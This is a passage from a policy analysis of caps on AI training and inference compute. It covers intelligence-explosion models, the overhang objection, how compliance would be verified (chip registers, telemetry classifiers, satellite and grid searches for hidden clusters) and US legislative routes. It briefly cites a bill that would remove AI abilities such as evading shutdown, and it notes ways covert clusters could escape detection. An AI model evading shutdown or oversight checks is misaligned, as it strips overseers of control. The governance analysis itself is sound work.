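The main proposals for training caps are much looser than either of these limits. The most compute-intensive innovation on the list used less than 4 × 10^23 FLOP across all its experiments, so even MIRI's cap of 10^24 would not have blocked any of the 36. Seven of the 23 innovations with known hardware used more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, though one only slightly exceeded it. Under the MIRI agreement, the experiments for those seven would have had to move to a monitored site. This helps explain why MIRI wants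 a separate ban on research.

Experiments are getting bigger. Excluding those that used negligible compute, their total compute has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and the capacity of the hardware they use has grown 2.1-fold. If both trends continue, the median innovation of 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and caps at those levels might slow progress. But researchers may be using more compute just because they have it. With less, they would probably run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones sooner.

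The study also misses a lot of compute. Papers rarely report failed experiments, and other groups often do the large-scale tests later. Barnett could not include closed companies' secret methods and left out post-training. The list counts every innovation equally, so losing half the innovations could mean losing far more or less than half the progress.

According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team studied the most valuable advances and found that the largest ones needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. This is compatible with Barnett's figures, which put the cost of the transformer's original experiments at about $56 on rented H100s and that of the Chinchilla experiments at about $150,000. A strict cap would have allowed the invention of the transformer but might have prevented the much larger runs that revealed its value.

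### Whether research could run away on a fixed stock of chips

Barnett's list covers the work of human researchers, but AI agents might find new methods much faster. Researchers use the term "software intelligence explosion" for runaway AI progress that needs no additional chips.

Whether AI progress can accelerate on a fixed stock of chips depends partly on diminishing returns, since each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. If doubling all research effort to date more than doubles the efficiency of AI, the same chips can do enough extra research to reach the next doubling sooner, and progress accelerates. If efficiency less than doubles, progress slows down. The return to research is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort, so the threshold for acceleration is 1.

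The simplest models of runaway AI progress assume that enough copies of a weak researcher can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, drops this assumption. In that model, AI has to need less compute to run, so that the same chips supply more automated research. It also has to take over more kinds of research task, or the tasks left to people will limit overall progress.

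For the first condition, Tadepalli estimates that the efficiency of running AI has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold. In logarithms, this gives

0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

which is barely above the threshold. The figure for the second condition is 3.45. It draws on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, combined with an estimate of how research work divides between short and long tasks.

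Both figures are very uncertain. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them, a figure Tadepalli warns against reading as the probability of a runaway. Slow growth in efficiency was the more likely obstacle in 80% of the simulations.

Tadepalli therefore suggests that policymakers who want to prevent a runaway should cap efficiency progress. The return would have to fall by only 6% at the central estimate, but by 60% at the top of the 95% range, where it is 2.52. Such a cap also seems hard to enforce directly, because efficiency can't be metered the way electricity can. In practice, regulators would have to restrict research or the compute available for it.

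Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute that researchers use for experiments, which many people expect to be the bottleneck. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how well extra research labour can replace compute, and gets opposite answers from two versions of its model. Labour replaces compute easily in the first version, but in the second, where experiments have to grow along with frontier models, extra labour is almost useless without a proportional increase in compute.

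A later review, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), also found that nobody knows whether experiments must grow with the largest training runs. If they must, the limited data suggest that a runaway on fixed compute is impossible. The review concludes that diminishing returns alone would probably not prevent a runaway. Training runs might slow it down, since they can take three months or more.

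Ho leans towards a bottleneck. He cites Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5 and has described many ideas that look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Ho still gives about a 15% chance to methods improving by five orders of magnitude in a single year. Coordination might be another obstacle. A company with millions of automated researchers could struggle to divide up their work and combine the results, according to a July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page.

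If AI research requires large experiments, a training cap limits research as well as the final model, because it also sets the size of the largest experiment. If small experiments are enough, the cap fails quickly. If algorithms improved by five orders of magnitude a year, a capability that initially needed a hundred times the capped compute would come within reach in less than five months. A training cap is therefore most dependable when research requires large experiments, which is also when a software-only runaway is unlikely. If small experiments are enough, regulators would have to rely mainly on limits on inference and R&D compute.

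### The overhang objection

Critics of pauses have long argued that a cap builds up potential progress, usually called an overhang, because companies keep buying chips and improving their methods while it lasts. When the cap ends or somebody breaks it, they say, a single training run can use everything that has accumulated, and capability jumps instead of rising in steps that people can get used to. In a related argument, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in 2023 that shorter timelines would probably bring a slower takeoff because less of a compute overhang would build up.

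The largest training runs could grow sharply when a cap ends. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the largest known data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At 40% of full speed, it could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in 19 days. If a cap at that level lasts three years and the hardware available for training keeps growing fivefold a year, then on the day the cap ends a developer could start a run 125 times larger than any before it. That figure is probably too high, because companies have less reason to build huge clusters for training runs that the cap forbids, but demand for inference would keep them buying chips.

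Even so, the jump would not usually take AI further than it would have gone without a cap. Developers would have made the same 125-fold increase during those three years, and would probably have found better methods along the way. But the world loses the intermediate models, which would have given people practice with weaker systems before stronger ones arrived. That loss matters a lot to people who expect society to adapt by trial and error, and less to those who want three more years of alignment research before anyone builds the stronger systems.

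A cap might also reduce the number of unused methods that build up while it is in force. In the model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, the length of task that AI can complete grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute for training and experiments, so halving one rate halves the other. Slower growth in compute would then leave fewer unused methods when the cap ends. They acknowledge that their assumptions, which rule out runaway progress from software alone, are contestable. The argument also applies better to a cap on R&D compute than to a cap on single training runs, which lets total research compute keep growing.

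Governments that choose to end a cap can raise it in steps. If they doubled the limit every six months, a 125-fold increase would take three and a half years. They would have good reason to go slowly, because methods discovered under a cap could behave unexpectedly above it. For example, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM quadrupled when compute rose 30-fold, so researchers confined to small models would have underestimated it.

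Raising the cap in steps does not help if a company or government breaks it, because the violator could make the whole jump at once while everyone else was still at the limit. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, adds that states expecting a prohibition might stockpile chips in advance. If countries put themselves first in this way, the overhang grows before the cap starts. The objection is therefore strongest against a cap that leaves enormous data centres in place with little supervision.

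### Lowering the cap on a schedule

Legislators could offset better methods by lowering the limit. To hold capability constant, the cap after t years would have to be

C(t) = C(0) / g^t

Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal included a ceiling that falls over time. Keep the Future Human makes both of its caps "adjustable as appropriate", and the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would let the parties change its thresholds after it takes effect. The table applies the formula to a cap that starts at 10^27 FLOP. It assumes that rental prices fall in line with chip performance per dollar, which has improved by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI.

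| Years after the law | Cap at g = 3 | Cost of a run at that cap | Cap at g = 10 | Cost of a run at that cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 FLOP | $1.4 billion | 10^27 FLOP | $1.4 billion |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^26 | $310 million | 10^26 | $94 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^25 | $16 million | 10^24 | $420,000 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^24 | $780,000 | 10^22 | $1,900 |

A rule that at first affects a handful of companies would, within five years, apply to well-funded university departments if g = 3 and to hobbyists if g = 10. Voters who supported the rule when it affected only a few companies might well object once it applied to hobbyists.

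A schedule that matched g exactly would also be much stricter than a fixed cap. Developers could keep using models they had trained in the first year, but new models could only equal them, so progress from training would stop. A cap that falls more slowly than methods improve would better suit someone who wants only to slow progress.

Nobody knows g, the yearly rate at which methods improve, well enough to lower the cap at the same pace. If the law lowers the cap threefold a year and methods improve tenfold, a capability that initially needs a hundred times the capped compute comes within the cap after 3.8 years, instead of two under a fixed cap. If the law lowers the cap tenfold a year and methods improve only threefold, the effective compute it allows falls by a factor of 3.3 every year, and the cap soon forbids models that everyone had considered safe.

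A regulator could instead measure progress each year by finding the least compute anyone had used to reach a fixed set of benchmark scores. It would then lower the cap by the percentage that this amount had fallen. Averaging over several years would prevent misleading results like the comparison of GPT-5 with Grok 4. But developers can train for particular benchmarks, and they keep their best methods secret, so this measure would be rough and would lag somewhat behind actual progress. Automatic reductions would at least spare legislators a yearly fight over who may change the cap.

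Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months, since estimates of g, the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year, run from 3 to 60. That seems too pessimistic if g is near 3. If dangerous models need ten times the compute the cap allows, a fixed cap lasts about two years at g = 3 and seven months at g = 60. His longer-term worry, that a single consumer chip might eventually be able to train a dangerous model, is harder to answer.

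### Cheaper chips and smaller clusters

Enforcement would become difficult well before that. Scher and Thiergart (2025) calculate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that, at g = 3, a model that takes 10,000 H100s to train needs only about 1,000 of them two years later.

At 40% of full speed, the 16 H100s that MIRI's agreement would leave unmonitored perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, or 1/5,000 of the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra. By the decay formula, that amount of computation would be enough to train a model as capable as Astra after almost eight years if g = 3, and after less than four if g = 10.

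Chips are improving too, so any rule written in FLOP/s will cover smaller and smaller clusters. If performance at a given price grows 49% a year, a chip that costs as much as an H100 does today would match 16 H100s in about seven years and reach MIRI's limit on its own. Keep the Future Human acknowledges that its own scheme could eventually cover individual GPUs. A regulator could spare small users by raising the limit as chips improve, but this would leave more compute unmonitored while the amount needed for dangerous training runs fell.

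An inference cap set in FLOP/s also misses the fast memory and fast connections between chips that agents need. A November 2026 entry on Epoch AI's *Publications* page reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so the same number of FLOP/s supported about 1.8 times as much agent work. If methods for running models also improve threefold a year, a system under an unchanged inference cap could do more than five times as much work a year later.

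## Checking compliance: chips, clusters and audits

To exceed a cap of 10^27 FLOP within a year, a company would have to run about 80,000 H100s continuously. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts (MW), so this cluster would need just over 100 MW. A building that uses this much power is hard to overlook, and the local utility has to plan for it years ahead.

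Regulators can also trace the chips from the start. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, and only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. In the worst case, governments could stop production at a handful of factories.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three jobs: monitoring known chips, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding hidden chips. The table, based on their comparison of proposals, shows some of the checks in the four that set compute limits.

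| Check | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Scher and colleagues | Miotti and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking of chip production | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Register of chip locations | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reports on compute use | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| On-site inspectors | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Remote off-switches | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Satellite searches | No | Yes | Yes | No |

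By their count, neither Aguirre nor Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a way to search for hidden clusters. This omission matters less for Aguirre, because only an enormous cluster could break his cap. Scher and colleagues need nearly every check because their limit is a thousand times lower.

### Registers of chips and clusters

A chip register would list every advanced chip with its owner and location, from the factory to the scrapyard. Manufacturers would supply sales records, and owners would report transfers. A regulator could then see who has enough chips to break the cap, but not how they use them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms and classes registers as a near-term option that needs engineering but no new research.

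The best public substitute for an official chip register has large gaps. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. If those chips performed like H100s and were all in one place, they could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in a month, though they are probably scattered among many owners. An official register would begin with similar gaps.

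Smuggling adds to the problem. *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls it indisputable that chips are reaching countries barred from buying them, including China, though nobody knows how many.

### Reports from data-centre operators

For billing, cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses, for how long, and how the chips are connected. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggest that regulators could use these records to check what developers report. Multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed and the rental time gives an upper limit on the compute used. For example, a customer who rents 20,000 H100s for 30 days cannot have performed more than 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the regulator can rule out a breach of a 10^27 cap without seeing any code.

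This works today for a single provider. But a customer may use several, so somebody has to add up the totals, and providers have to verify their customers' identities, as banks do. Some developers also own their data centres or are closely tied to a cloud company, which makes the provider a less independent source. Checking is harder still for European regulators because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that developers could volunteer their cloud records as proof of compliance.

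Billing records do not show whether a customer was training a model or running one. A classifier can often distinguish the two from the chips' physical behaviour, because training takes more calculation per token and uses power and memory differently. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine readings a second apart, including power, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, without access to code or data. On the hardest disguised workloads, which it had not seen before, accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%.

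Even at its headline accuracy, the classifier would raise many false alarms, because it wrongly flags about 3% of jobs that are not training runs. If 10 of 1,000 jobs in a data centre were training runs, the classifier would probably catch all 10, but it would also flag about 30 of the other 990, so about three quarters of its alarms would be false. It would still be useful, because an auditor would have about 40 jobs to examine instead of 1,000.

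The largest machines in the study had eight chips, far fewer than a frontier training run uses. Rahman and Tajdari also assume that nobody can falsify the readings. Guaranteeing this would take additional security hardware when the suspected violator owns the chips.

### Inspections

Inspectors can count chips, compare serial numbers with the register, and check that the power supply and network match what the owner declared. Ansari rates inspections as ready to use, and nuclear inspectors have done similar work for decades. But inspections take a lot of labour, and a visit reveals little about what the chips were computing a month earlier.

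Inspectors also have to arrive with little or no warning. The Chip Security Act, an American bill against chip smuggling, lists "periodic on-site audits" as one way for companies to comply. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that this wording does not require surprise visits, which would give owners less time to move evidence. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound, and a statute could easily require surprise visits.

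Scher and colleagues would start with inspectors who have continuous access to the chips. Only clusters of up to 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, could stay outside monitored buildings, so this would be a much larger job than auditing a few frontier companies. But a regulator who knows where the chips are has less need to search for them later.

### Checking a declared training run

A developer that reports a run gives the regulator several figures to compare. Suppose it declares a model with 1 trillion active parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives

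6 × 10^12 × 10^14 = 6 × 10^26 FLOP

At 40% of full speed, 100,000 H100s would need about 174 days for this, and at 130 MW they would use about 540 gigawatt-hours of electricity. If the electricity bill or the rental records show twice as much, the developer needs to explain the difference.

Erben and colleagues consider this comparison highly feasible under the EU's AI Act, which already lets regulators ask for the figures. However, honest estimates based on hardware can differ from those based on parameters by a factor of two. The study gives a more than tenfold gap as an example of an implausible discrepancy. That tolerance may be acceptable for a reporting threshold but is far too loose for a cap. A developer could report just under 10^27 FLOP and use several times as much without the discrepancy proving anything, so a regulator enforcing a cap would also need detailed logs.

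Compute estimates based on benchmark scores, like Epoch AI's, would help regulators choose which developers to audit. But an honest developer can look suspicious if it has better methods, and secret models have no public scores to base an estimate on.

Re-running part of the training would give stronger evidence. The developer saves copies of the model's weights at intervals and records which data it used between them. An auditor picks some intervals at random, repeats the calculations and checks that the results match. If the developer had falsified 100 of 1,000 intervals, checking 30 random intervals would expose the fraud about 96% of the time. For a run of 10^27 FLOP, that check would take 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost about $42 million in rented chips, a minor expense for the developer but a significant one for a small regulator. Ansari classes the method as needing more research, partly because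 both sides would have to trust the computers that do the checking.

Re-running a declared job does not show whether the developer also ran undeclared jobs on its chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording timestamped fingerprints of all data that enters or leaves a data centre. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if the data changes but does not reveal the content. The operator would later have to show that its declared jobs account for the recorded traffic. The method applies only to data centres that the regulator already knows about.

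### Searching for undeclared clusters

Smaller clusters are much harder to find. The first three columns of the table are based on Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis, and the last on the assumption that the chips run at 40% of full speed.

| H100s | Power | What is visible from outside | Compute in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A large site that would be difficult to conceal | 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP |
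| 10,000 | 10 MW | Unusually heavy cooling equipment for the building's size | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling equipment like that of many commercial buildings | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

In one test, a satellite-image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their detection limit of about 10,000 H100s rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. But they assume that nobody is trying to hide a data centre, and they cannot rule out concealed clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

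These searches suit a cap of 10^27 FLOP, at least for now. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could exceed a cap of 10^25 FLOP in under ten months, and 80 H100s could exceed MIRI's cap of 10^24 in a year. No satellite would find either cluster, so a low cap depends on tracking chips from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if tracking works, governments need to search only for chips that people already had when the agreement began.

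Electricity records can narrow the search if utilities cooperate. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers a covert project of about 20,000 H100s, which would draw 32 MW, as much as 26,000 homes. Splitting the project into groups of 2,000 chips would require ten sites of 3.3 MW each, and the paper estimates that fewer than a thousand places in the United States could plausibly host one. If inspectors chose at random among 1,000 candidates, they would need about 260 visits for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten. A national agency could manage that within months, but smaller sites would leave many more places to check.

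People may be the best source of evidence about violations. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent layers of verification: chip security features, devices that monitor traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They think the last three could provide some assurance with little preparation, though nobody knows how much, because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A large covert project needs electricians and engineers as well as researchers, and any of them might reveal it.

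Combining checks helps even if each is unreliable. If three independent checks each miss half of all violations, only one violation in eight goes undetected. The benefit shrinks if the same few insiders can defeat several checks at once.

### Features built into chips

A chip that counted its own operations and reported them securely would settle many of these questions. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for this, but Ansari considers them weak evidence against a dishonest owner because Nvidia designed them for debugging. Chip companies would need an estimated 18 months to four years to develop a tamper-resistant meter, which would then take about four more years to become widespread. If work began now, meters would be common between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. If methods improved threefold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would have fallen about 400-fold by mid-2032.

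Location checks are closer to deployment. A trusted server sends a chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply after 5 milliseconds means the chip is within 750 kilometres of the server. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. By one estimate, the servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. CSET concludes that a central system of this kind, with inspections to follow up leads, is the best available approach, though it has significant shortcomings. The system shows only where a chip is, so under a cap it would mainly help keep the register accurate.

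American legislators may soon require something similar. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an MIT Technology Review interview with Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act. Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could track its chips, although its trade association had called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". In November, the bill was one of three being considered for the annual defence bill. Rehman notes that the version a House committee passed gives the government up to a year to impose the requirement on exported chips.

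In attestation, a chip produces a signed statement about the software it is running, using a key the manufacturer built into the hardware. In principle, a developer could use this to prove how much compute a run took without revealing the model. Ansari reported in April 2026 that the technology did not yet cover jobs on several GPUs at once. NVIDIA now says its Vera Rubin system extends it across a full rack of 72 GPUs, but a run on 100,000 GPUs would still span about 1,400 racks. *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave among the cloud companies adopting the technology. The commercial version is also meant to protect customers' data in shared data centres, which is easier than stopping a government from tampering with chips it owns.

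Ansari argues that governments should aim for chips that reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, rather than wait for tamper-proof chips. This seems right for a cap, because a broken seal gives inspectors a reason to visit while a training run is still under way.

### Why training and inference limits need different checks

A training cap limits a total, so a regulator needs records that cover months of work and, under Aguirre's counting rule, any earlier models the model derives from. An inference cap limits a rate, which a company could exceed for one afternoon and obey the rest of the year. Inspectors who visit a site on 12 random days a year have about a 98% chance of arriving during a 100-day training run, but only a 3% chance of arriving on the one day a company breaks an inference cap. Occasional visits are therefore reasonable for training, but inference needs continuous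 measurement.

A data centre's size can help regulators check compliance with a cap on inference. A site with fewer than 100,000 H100s cannot exceed 10^20 FLOP/s by itself, so a regulator enforcing Aguirre's limit could concentrate on the few larger sites. But separate sites can also work together on one problem, and power meters cannot show whether they do. Regulators would need to know which sites exchange results, perhaps from records of their network traffic.

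The MIRI agreement permits most inference and restricts training, so its inspectors have to tell them apart. The reinforcement learning used in modern training makes this harder because most of the work can be inference. The model generates many answers and then learns from the best ones. In INTELLECT-2, a public project, the computers that generated answers used four times as much compute as those that updated the model. A classifier applied to one of the generating chips could correctly label its work as inference and still miss the training run.

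Barnett suggests that if nobody trusts the monitors, states could give one another full access to their workloads or, as a last resort, switch the chips off and let foreign inspectors confirm it. A shutdown is easy to verify, but the owners would lose all their income from inference, so governments that want to keep AI services running have good reason to pay for better monitoring.

### Training across many sites

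Developers can now train a model on computers in different places. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link several of their own clusters from communities that train over the internet with nobody in overall control.

Linked company clusters are not much harder to detect. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10,000 MW training run across a dozen sites. The sites would average more than 800 MW each, about six times the draw of 100,000 H100s. Sites that large would be hard to miss, though a regulator would have to add up the compute from all twelve.

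Community training is a greater problem for a low cap. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest such runs had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute behind frontier models. They had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs had grown fivefold a year. The largest active network performed 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, enough to reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 13 days.

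At the same growth rate, community runs would reach Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP about two and a half years after that December 2025 estimate. Epoch AI doubts that they will catch up with the frontier this decade, but they could reach a fixed cap without doing so, because the frontier keeps moving. Epoch's comparisons with volunteer science projects and the Bitcoin network suggest room for runs 50 to 5,000 times larger than today's, or about 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Aguirre's limit is near the top of that range.

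Spreading a run so widely also wastes compute. By a rough extrapolation from small tests, a run across 10,000 locations would need six times as much compute for the same performance, so a model trained this way under a compute cap would be weaker. The projects so far have been public, so regulators know about them, but regulators would have more trouble deciding whom to hold responsible when thousands of participants each contribute a little.

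### Privacy and surveillance

Several of these checks would give governments information they could abuse. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose trade secrets, hold back innovation and concentrate power. Staff interviews might rely on lie detectors, which an authoritarian government could use for other purposes. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement creates some authoritarian risks and might leak sensitive information, but think the present course is riskier. Off-switches could also threaten sovereignty, because whoever controls them could disable another country's computers. Ansari expects many states to refuse them.

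The usual reply is that only a few companies and clusters would be covered. Baker and colleagues limit their methods to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, and prefer checks that keep models, data and code confidential. Physical readings and traffic fingerprints both fit this approach. The reply is convincing under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, because few people would have any contact with the inspectors. A regulator could ignore every cluster below 10 MW, which would leave somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide to consider, most of which do not train frontier models.

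The reply is much weaker for a low cap. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres draw more than 0.1 MW, and MIRI's 16-chip rule would extend to many universities and startups. The search for violators would also affect people who own no AI chips, because officials looking for a cluster of 100 H100s in electricity records would have to sift through data on millions of ordinary businesses.

A statute could limit the loss of privacy by exempting small clusters from monitoring and forbidding officials to use the data for anything except checking compliance. But if legislators later lower the cap to keep up with better methods, they will have to lower the exemption threshold too. Monitoring is therefore likely to intrude least in the first year, and each reduction in the cap should require a new vote on the added surveillance.

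## Enacting a cap: national law, constitutional limits and treaties

An American president can ask companies to stay under a compute limit, but probably only Congress can make all of them do so. A state could limit the companies that do business there, and a treaty could extend a limit to other countries. So far, no government has used any of these routes to forbid training above a set amount.

### Who has the authority

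An executive order is the quickest way to enact a cap, but the weakest. President Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make developers report large training runs. Forbidding those runs would be much harder to justify under the same law. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during that war without authority from Congress. Under the more recent major questions doctrine, the Court requires clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question of vast economic or political importance. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of the legal challenges that AI rules would face in American courts, concludes that agencies would need a new statute, though emergency powers might be enough in a true emergency. A later president can also revoke an order in a day, as President Trump did with Biden's.

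States need no special grant of power to regulate business. California could forbid companies to sell access to any model that exceeded a cap, even if the training happened in Texas. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a similar California rule on pork, although farmers in other states raised nearly all the pigs it affected. But Congress can override state law, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. States also cannot sign treaties, so a state cap could become part of an international agreement only if the federal government adopted it.

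A treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate, which is very hard to get for anything controversial. Congress can instead approve an international agreement by ordinary majorities in both houses, as it did in 1972 for the first Soviet-American limits on the number of missile launchers. Either way, Congress would probably also have to pass a statute to make the cap enforceable against private companies.

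### From a pause to an international agency

Aguirre's plan in Keep the Future Human uses several of these routes in turn. In his example, the president first asks companies, on national security grounds, to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. American diplomats urge other countries to do the same and warn that the United States may lift its pause if they refuse.

Within about a year, an executive order or an existing agency would set up American licensing. Companies would register every run above 10^25 FLOP. Chip makers would have to build in controls so that any tightly connected cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s needed regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. The United States, China and the other countries that make advanced chips would then negotiate an agreement and create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Members would get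 technical help, while export controls would keep high-end chips from countries that stayed out. Finally, chips would send usage data directly to the agency, which would agree with member countries on limits that were legally binding in each country. The agency could lower the limits as algorithms improved or raise them if developers could prove their systems safe.

The opening request needs no legal authority, so it could happen quickly, but a company could ignore it. Companies that agreed with each other to comply might face antitrust suits, because competitors would be promising to limit what they make. The Defense Production Act offers some protection for voluntary agreements that the government approves.

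The second step is the most legally doubtful. Registration resembles what Biden's order required, but making data centres ask a federal official for permission to compute is the kind of power that the major questions doctrine reserves for Congress. If Mark and Scher are right, Aguirre's plan needs a statute about a year earlier than his example suggests. Legislators would do better to start drafting it on the day of the request.

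### The Sanders-Casar bill

The bill that Senator Sanders and Representative Casar introduced in September 2026 includes a temporary compute limit. Its pause starts at 10^25 operations, a hundredth of Aguirre's cap, and lasts until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has issued clear rules. The bill's permanent ban on superintelligence doesn't specify a compute threshold.

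Stan reports that after the pause, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Developers would also have to submit plans before starting work and get final approval before public release, Roll Call reports. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, published before the bill's text, adds that the agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their lives. It would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as evading shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence.

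Because the end of the pause is tied to staffing, a president who disliked the pause would want to fill the department quickly, while senators who liked it could prolong it by refusing to confirm anyone. Congress could also prolong it by accident if it neglected the department's budget. A fixed end date, with a vote needed to extend it, would be more predictable.

Cappelletti (2026) writes in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. Employees at leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, have endorsed it. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

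Some people who share the sponsors' worries also think the bill goes too far. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has called for an AI agency since 2023 and could accept a pause of several years. But Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposes a ban that is both permanent and unilateral. He objects mostly to the part of the bill that has no compute figure. A cap with a review date, especially one that other countries also adopted, would avoid his objection.

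### Limits on electricity and construction

Some proposals would limit compute indirectly. Resilience's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026) introduces the Limits to AI Act, a proposal from a group that campaigns against economic growth, and bases its case largely on the energy and water that data centres consume. The article also names loss of control as a danger, but it gives its figures in gigawatts and includes no FLOP threshold.

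A limit on electricity would work as a rough compute cap. A site restricted to 100 megawatts would need about a year to perform 10^27 FLOP on H100s. But the same site could perform more computation each year as chips became more efficient, and the limit would apply equally to data centres that store films and bank records and those that train frontier models.

In March 2026 Senator Sanders proposed another indirect limit, a moratorium on building new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would slow the growth of total compute but let developers keep using existing data centres.

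### Changing the number without a new law

Because better algorithms weaken a fixed cap, somebody has to be able to lower it. American courts would probably let Congress give an agency that power. In 2001 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that requires the Environmental Protection Agency to set numerical limits on air pollution at the level needed to protect public health. A compute statute could likewise require an agency to keep the cap low enough to prevent a runaway, and specify which evidence counts. The wording would have to be explicit, because since 2024 courts no longer defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

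The time it takes to write a rule is a bigger problem than the legal authority to write one. An agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, take comments, answer them and then defend the result in court, which can take years. Mark and Scher consider these procedures the largest obstacle to licensing AI, because models change faster than agencies can write rules. If methods improve tenfold a year, a cap proposed at the start of a two-year rulemaking would be a hundred times too high by the end.

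Drug law has a faster procedure. The Attorney General can ban a new drug for two years, after 30 days' notice, to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. The Supreme Court upheld this power in 1991, even though people can go to prison for breaking the ban. An AI agency with the same power could lower a cap within weeks and hold the full proceedings afterwards.

Existing AI laws differ on who can change a compute threshold. The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, but the Parliament or the member states' governments can block the change. The Act names better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. In California, a state department only recommends changes to the definitions in SB 53, and the legislature decides.

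Congress could let an agency set the cap anywhere between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP and require a new vote to go lower. If the agency started at the top of that range and lowered the cap to match efficiency gains, it would reach the bottom in about four years if efficiency improved threefold a year, or in two years if it improved tenfold. By then the cap would affect far more people than it did under the original law, so returning to Congress seems right.

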